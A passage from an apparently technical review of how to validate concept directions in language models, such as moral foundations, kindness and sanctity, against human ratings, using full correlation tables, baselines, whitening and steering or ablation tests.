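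However, the comparison covers only pairs with the same name. Since all moral directions have something in common, a care direction from one set might resemble the other set's fairness direction as much as its care direction. Computing all 36 similarities would show whether this happens. If the names are right, the six matching pairs should score clearly higher than the other 30.

The vignette directions also resembled each other, with average similarities of 0.42 to 0.62 depending on the layer. Reblitz-Richardson treats this as a replication of the common moral component. But these directions all used the same set of neutral sentences, which can produce high similarities by itself. In one of the study's controls, six non-moral properties contrasted with a single neutral set had an average similarity of 0.53. The vignettes therefore provide weak evidence that the six directions are named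 correctly and almost no evidence that their common component is specifically moral.

### Disputes over the theory

Psychologists disagree about which moral foundations exist, whereas researchers mostly agree on what valence ratings should measure. Supporters of the theory of dyadic morality argue that all moral judgements are based on perceived harm, so a sanctity violation seems wrong because people sense a victim. Another theory, morality as cooperation, divides morality into seven domains. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (Malik, Youk and colleagues, 2025) presents a crowd-sourced dictionary for this theory and compares it with the eMFD in ten analyses. A direction might match one dictionary better simply because the two divide morality differently.

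The theory's categories have also changed. MFQ-2 replaces fairness with equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). The two can conflict, since paying everyone the same satisfies equality but not proportionality when some people work harder. A single fairness direction might represent either. Yu and colleagues averaged the two scores, so a direction that raised one and lowered the other could appear to have no effect. The Reddit corpus labels them separately, which would allow a more precise test.

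The division into individualizing and binding foundations is also in doubt. Yu and colleagues describe research that found considerable variation across societies in how the foundations relate to each other, and no single higher-order pattern that holds everywhere. The two-group structure may be typical mainly of Western, educated populations. If so, a language model that lacks it doesn't necessarily misrepresent human morality.

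Translated dictionaries let researchers look for the same categories in other languages, but they can't show that speakers of those languages would have come up with these categories themselves. The Japanese dictionary has 718 terms based on the English list. *How social media expression can reveal personality* uses a Chinese version with 590 words and phrases. *Broadening the study of morality in multiparty settings through a novel dictionary* (Husson, 2024) applies French, German, Italian and Spanish versions to party manifestos.

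Defenders can reply that foundations may overlap and still be useful. People's questionnaire answers usually fall along several correlated dimensions, and brain-imaging studies have found overlapping activity with distinguishable patterns. Moral values measured with the theory also predict behaviour outside the laboratory, such as vaccination rates in US counties. Defenders can also view splitting fairness in two as a normal improvement in response to evidence.

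Moral foundations theory doesn't have to be true for its data to be useful in checking a direction. Even if psychologists invented the category of sanctity, a model might still have a direction for it, provided that people can apply the category consistently. Disputes about the theory matter most for broader conclusions. Distinct directions don't prove that human morality has several foundations, because a model could learn the distinctions from how people write. Yu and colleagues similarly warn in their appendix against treating the relations between directions as a direct test of the theory. Their main text is less cautious and presents the separation between directions as support for pluralism.

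### Does a sanctity direction represent disgust?

Sanctity is the foundation whose direction is easiest to mislabel. *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* describes it as involving disgust at what is impure. A direction built by contrasting sanctity violations with neutral sentences might represent moral impurity, physical disgust or general unpleasantness, because all three would separate the two groups.

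Telling the three explanations apart requires words for which their predictions differ. In the table, 1 means a high projection and 0 means a low one.

| Words | If it represents sanctity | If it represents disgust | If it represents unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| impure and disgusting, such as *defilement* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| impure but not disgusting, such as *blasphemy* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| disgusting but morally innocent, such as *vomit* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
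| only unpleasant, such as *bankruptcy* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| neutral, such as *chair* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If human sanctity ratings follow the first column of predictions and the test contains only words like *defilement* and *chair*, all three directions have a correlation of 1 with the ratings. With equal numbers of all five types of word, the correlation is still 1 for the sanctity direction but falls to 0.41 for the unpleasantness direction and 0.17 for the disgust direction. Real ratings would be less tidy, but the same principle applies. Only the words in the three middle rows distinguish the directions, and a list of typical sanctity words contains few of them.

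Words for the virtue can also help distinguish a sanctity direction from one for disgust or unpleasantness. A direction that runs from sacred to defiled should put *holy* at the opposite end from *defilement*, well beyond *chair*. A disgust direction should put *holy* and *chair* close together, since neither is disgusting. An unpleasantness direction should put *holy* with other pleasant words, such as *birthday*.

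The eMFD would be a poor source of ratings for this test. Its developers noticed that words with high sanctity scores relate to sexual violence, racism and exploitation. These are unpleasant and harmful as well as degrading, so an unpleasantness direction might match the scores better than a true sanctity direction. It would be better to ask people directly how strongly each word suggests a violation of something pure or sacred, and to have other people rate the same words for disgust and valence.

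The sanctity raters should include religious and non-religious people, with a separate average for each group, since the two may disagree about words such as *blasphemy*.

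## Does a match show that the direction carries that concept and that the model uses it?

A direction can correlate highly with human ratings of one concept and still represent a related one. For example, a direction that matches sanctity ratings may represent disgust, and the same doubt arises for less disputed concepts. Researchers can reduce this doubt by comparing each direction with several human scales. Even if the direction does represent the named concept, the model may not use it when producing text. Testing whether it does requires experiments that change the model's vectors.

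### Overlap between directions and between human scales

Kozlowski and colleagues used seed words to build 28 directions in Gemma 3, which correlate with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. The directions overlap with each other, and so do the human scales. To test whether they overlap in the same way, the researchers compared the cosine similarity of each pair of directions in Gemma 3 12B with the correlation between the corresponding human scales. Across the 378 pairs, the two measures correlated at 0.76. When the researchers used correlations between the words' projections instead of cosine similarities, the figure was 0.82 for the surveyed words and 0.73 for the whole vocabulary.

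The 28 directions can't all be one direction for general approval, because their cosine similarities would then all be close to 1 or −1, and many are below 0.05. But the directions could overlap much as the human scales do even if none contained anything of its own concept. Each could consist of some approval plus noise from its particular seed words, with a lot of approval in kind–cruel and very little in fast–slow, as in people's ratings.

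Principal component analysis suggests that approval could explain a lot. Three components account for 40% to 55% of the variance in the words' projections onto the 28 directions, compared with about 11% if the directions were unrelated. In Gemma models of all three sizes, bad–good contributes most to the first component, and this component matches the first component of the human ratings. The second component matches less well, since it separates power from weakness in people's ratings but separates words like *spicy* and *fiery* from words like *plain* in the models.

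In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found a similar pattern in the hidden layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. They compared 32 directions with ratings of 360 words, averaging each word's activations over four short prompts, such as a request to define it. Correlations ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. Again, the first component closely matched approval in people's ratings, and the second and third matched less well.

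### Testing every direction against every scale

A stricter test is to correlate every direction with every human scale and check whether each direction correlates most strongly with its matching scale. For the 28 directions in Gemma, this would give 784 correlations. Kozlowski and colleagues report only the 28 between matching directions and scales, although they have the data for the rest. The example below uses three directions and invented correlations.

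| Direction | Good–bad ratings | Kind–cruel ratings | Soft–hard ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| good–bad | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| kind–cruel | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| soft–hard | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

The full table supports two of the three matches. The soft–hard and good–bad directions each clearly fit their own scale best. But the kind–cruel direction matches the good–bad ratings better than the kindness ratings, and the good–bad direction predicts the kindness ratings slightly better than the kind–cruel direction does. Someone who reported only the values for the matching pairs (0.66, 0.55 and 0.58) would count all three as successes.

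Noise in the ratings can distort comparisons along a row. If the good–bad ratings had a reliability of 0.90 and the kindness ratings one of 0.70, the ceilings would be 0.95 and 0.84, and the kind–cruel direction's correlations would both be about 65% of their ceilings. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.75, the gap between 0.62 and 0.55 is about 2.2 standard errors with 301 words but 0.8 with 45. Comparisons down a column are simpler because every direction is compared with the same noisy ratings.

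After the correction for noise, the kind–cruel direction matches ratings of kindness and goodness equally well, so the match doesn't justify the more specific name. As with sanctity and disgust, words on which the two scales disagree, such as *victory* and *profit*, could show which name fits better. People may well find these words good but not kind.

If all 28 directions mainly reflected approval, they would all match the same scale best, so only one would match its own scale best. Random directions would also produce about one such match on average. Neither approval nor chance could explain 20 or more.

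### Baselines

Four simple alternatives should do worse than the direction on the same words and ratings.

| Baseline | How to build it | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | average the differences between randomly paired words, using as many pairs as the real direction | the match is due to chance |
| Word frequency | rank the words by how common they are | the direction may represent frequency |
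| Static embedding | use the same seed words in GloVe or a similar embedding | the match needs nothing beyond general patterns of word use |
| General valence | use a well-tested valence direction | the name is too specific |

Computing the baseline for random directions is safer than relying on a formula. The formula predicts a standard deviation of about 0.06 for correlations between unrelated measures of 301 words. But a few components often dominate the variance of word vectors, so many random directions order the words in similar ways. If that order happens to resemble the ratings, chance correlations can be much larger.

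Word frequency and static embeddings can match human ratings about as well as directions in a language model do. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, scored directions by how often they put two words in the same order as people did. On the ratings that Grand and colleagues collected, frequency alone scored 58%, while random scores got 49%. Seed-word directions scored 64% in GloVe, 64% in BERT and 57% in RoBERTa. On ratings of word complexity, frequency scored 65%.

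If GloVe, a much simpler system that learned from word use, matches the human ratings as well as the direction does, the match is no evidence of anything special about the language model, though the direction's name may still be right. A tie with a valence direction is a more serious problem, because it leaves no reason to call the direction "kindness" rather than "pleasantness".

### When the words or seeds are at fault

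A poor match can come from the choice of test words. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked 247 people to rate kinds of people, such as judges, toddlers and thugs, on 17 dimensions including age, gender, race and strength. They compared these ratings and three older sets with directions in 12 static embeddings. The average correlation was 0.32. The choice of dimension affected the match more than the choice of embedding or method, and gender matched much better than race.

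Most of this difference arose because dimensions were measured more accurately when their average ratings varied more. Accuracy and variance correlated at 0.91. Joseph and Morgan point out that a list of people strongly associated with a race but not with a gender might reverse the ranking. In a full table of directions and scales, a scale on which the test words hardly differ therefore tends to score lower, even if the direction represents it well.

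The choice of test words can also make a concept seem absent. Bolukbasi and colleagues published embeddings from which they had tried to remove gender bias. The gender direction in those embeddings had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's beliefs on the team's own list of occupations, but 0.4 on Joseph and Morgan's list.

Seed words can cause failures too. For gender, using the survey scale's own words instead of *he* and *she* lowered the correlation by about 0.5. One way to check seed words is to leave out each in turn and see whether it falls at the correct end of a direction built from the others. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* proposes a reliability coefficient for seed lists based on simulated documents. The survey that Kozlowski and colleagues used also comes from Boutyline and Johnston's (2025) project on making such directions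 more reliable. But consistency among seed words can't confirm that a direction measures the concept it is named after, because seed words that all express approval are also consistent with each other.

Erk and Apidianaki tried to repair weak directions with human ratings. A direction fitted to the ratings alone overfitted, as probes with more weights than words do, and scored just 54% on new words in GloVe. They then combined two goals, fitting the ratings $y_i$ and staying close to the seed-word direction $d$. The core of the method is to choose the direction $f$ that minimises

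$$\alpha\sum_i\left(x_i\cdot f-c\,y_i-b\right)^2+(1-\alpha)\left(1-\cos(d,f)\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of word $i$, $b$ and $c$ adjust for the rating scale, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two goals. They also added the seed words themselves with extreme ratings. The scores rose from 64% to 80% in GloVe, from 64% to 71% in BERT and from 57% to 69% in RoBERTa.

The scoring exaggerates these gains. Erk and Apidianaki compared each new word with the other new words and with the words used for fitting. If the direction puts the fitted words in the right order, guessing the average rating for every new word would get 75% of the comparisons with fitted words right. With 40 fitted and 10 new words, guessing the average would score about 72% overall. The repaired direction in GloVe beats this score, but those in BERT and RoBERTa don't. The squared errors show the same pattern.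 Guessing the average would give an error of about 1, compared with about 0.7 for GloVe and 2 for the other two models. An error of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.55 with the ratings.

The scoring also helps explain why repair seemed to work best where seed words had failed. It added 27 percentage points in the weakest fifth of cases and only 2 in the strongest fifth. A method that scores at least 72% almost automatically will raise the lowest scores most. Any further agreement between a repaired direction and ratings of the same property is also only a held-out test.

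### The dispute over whitening

Some researchers treat overlap between directions as a problem to remove. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) call concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are an example, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. Park and colleagues want such concepts to have perpendicular directions, so that steering one does not change the other.

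The difficulty is that the angles between a model's vectors are partly arbitrary. A model scores a possible next word $y$ by the dot product of a vector $\lambda$ for the text so far and the word's unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)\cdot(A\gamma(y))=\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)$$

so one could transform both sets of vectors without changing a single prediction. But the angles would change. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, for example, turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* distinguishes versions of the hypothesis by which representations they treat as the same.

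Park and colleagues settle the angles with a transformation called whitening,

$$g(y)=\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\gamma(y)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. After whitening, the vectors vary equally in all directions. In Llama 2 7B, most of the 27 concepts they tested then had nearly perpendicular directions. Steering from male to female made the model favour *queen* over *king*, but it didn't make the model favour *King* over *king*, so capitalisation was unaffected.

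When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened their embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They argue that people's judgements draw on the variance that related concepts share, so removing it distorts the concepts. On this view, the overlap between kindness and softness is part of what the words mean.

The drop could also come from noise. Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation, which magnifies the weakest components. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) report in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* that the largest variance in Gemma 2's unembedding vectors is about 160,000 times the smallest. Whitening would therefore magnify the weakest component about 400 times relative to the strongest. A direction built from ten seed pairs contains some noise in every component, and whitening would magnify this noise too.

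A control from the same study could help separate the two explanations. Acharya and colleagues tested whether whitening makes it easier to carry concept directions from one language to another. They compared it with a fake version that stretched the vectors by the same factors but along random directions. The real version beat alignment without whitening in 50.3% of cases and the fake one in 51.0%, so the specific directions made no detectable difference. If fake whitening also lowered agreement with human ratings by 20%, the drop would not be evidence that the overlaps are meaningful.

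Even if the drop is real, it doesn't refute Park and colleagues' method, which was designed for clean interventions, not for matching human judgement. Their derivation assumes that a random word's value on one concept reveals little about its value on the other. That is plausible for language and gender but not for kindness and softness, which are correlated in people's ratings. Kozlowski and colleagues accept that whitening reduces side effects, but they ran their own interventions without it. Their result is evidence against using whitened directions to measure how people understand a concept, at least in the embedding matrices they tested.

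Whitening might affect hidden-layer activations differently from unembedding vectors. Acharya and colleagues found that differences between unembedding vectors lie mostly in high-variance directions, which whitening shrinks, while concept directions in the final layer's activations lie mostly in low-variance directions. Neither Park and colleagues nor Kozlowski and Boutyline tested whitening in the middle layers, where researchers do most of their steering.

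Other evidence on whitening is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* reports that a sparse autoencoder trained in 2025 found no meaningful features in the unembedding matrix without whitening. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats near-zero overlap after whitening as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenge that inference in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. After whitening, they found nearly perpendicular vectors for joy and sadness, for categories of randomly chosen words, and even in an untrained matrix. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, cosine similarities between random vectors have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so one should expect nearly right angles by default.

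A defence in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language* presents a baseline suggesting that high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the original result. But it also reports that shuffled vectors still produce right angles if one category's word list contains the other's. We can judge such cases against human ratings. People rate *joy* and *sadness* as opposites in valence, so a representation in which the two are unrelated leaves out a relation that matters to people, even if it is useful for steering.

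### Does the model use the direction?

A correlation with ratings can't show whether a model uses a direction, because it only describes where the words lie. To test the effect on behaviour, Kozlowski and colleagues asked Gemma whether it associated a word more with, say, *kind* or *cruel*. They then moved the word's vector along one of the 28 directions by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and asked again. They measured the probability of the positive answer relative to the negative one,

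$$\frac{p(\text{kind})}{p(\text{kind})+p(\text{cruel})}$$

and averaged it over ten opposite pairs and both orders of the answers.

Moving a word along one direction also changed the model's answers on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two directions. In the smallest model, answers shifted by about 10 percentage points on average for the most closely aligned pairs. If the beauty and kindness directions overlap, moving a word towards *beautiful* necessarily moves it along the kindness direction too. The model's answers could still have stayed the same, so the changes in them are evidence that later layers respond to the word's position.

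But it also shows why successful steering can't confirm that a direction's name is right. If moving *winter* towards *beautiful* makes the model call it kinder, then a change in answers about kindness doesn't prove that the direction represents kindness. Another full table would address this, with a row for each direction moved and a column for each question asked. If the names are right, moving a direction should change the answers to its matching question most. Kozlowski and Boutyline plot part of this for their 32 directions, comparing the effect on the matching question with the largest effect on any other.

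The questions in the Gemma experiments are another limitation, because the possible answers are the seed words used to build the direction. Moving *winter* towards *kind* makes its vector more similar to the vector for *kind*, and the model may choose *kind* simply because of that similarity. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed only the activations at the tokens of the word being judged, so they didn't push the model directly towards an answer. A stronger test would use behaviour that doesn't involve the seed words, such as how a character described with the altered word acts in a story.

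Kozlowski and Boutyline's comparison of model sizes is the clearest evidence that how well a direction matches human ratings does not determine how much it affects behaviour. The directions matched the ratings about equally well in the 3-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but steering changed the larger model's answers only about a tenth as much, even on the matching question. They think the larger model resists steering.

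There are two other possible reasons. They changed the small model 30% of the way through its layers but the large one halfway through, by which point other tokens may already have taken up information about the word. They also measured effects in percentage points, which shrink when a model is nearly certain of its answer. This happened in Qwen3 1.7B, where many effects looked close to zero until they used log-odds, and it could also have happened in the large Llama.

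Comparing a direction with human ratings can't replace a steering test, or the reverse, because a direction can do well on one and badly on the other. Sun and colleagues' arousal axis ordered words badly but still changed the arousal of generated text. Wartena's concreteness direction ordered nouns well but failed as a way to edit their meanings.

Steering also needs a baseline, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model. In Gemma and Llama, Acharya and colleagues found that pushing activations along high-variance directions worsened the models' predictions of text more than pushing along low-variance ones. A random direction of the same length may therefore do more general damage than a concept direction. A fairer control divides its length between high- and low-variance directions in about the same proportions as the concept direction, and the researcher should check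 that the text remains equally fluent with both.

Adding a direction shows that the model responds to it, but not that the model needs it. To test that, one can remove the direction from a word's vector $x$:

$$x'=x-\frac{x\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d$$

Removing a direction gives every word a projection of zero on it. If the model relies on a kindness direction, its judgements of which words are kind should then agree much less with people's, while its judgements of which are fast should barely change. Because kindness overlaps with approval, its judgements of good and bad would probably also agree somewhat less with people's, so the comparison again needs several scales. If nothing changed, the model might still use the concept, since it could carry the same information in another direction or recover it from the surrounding text.
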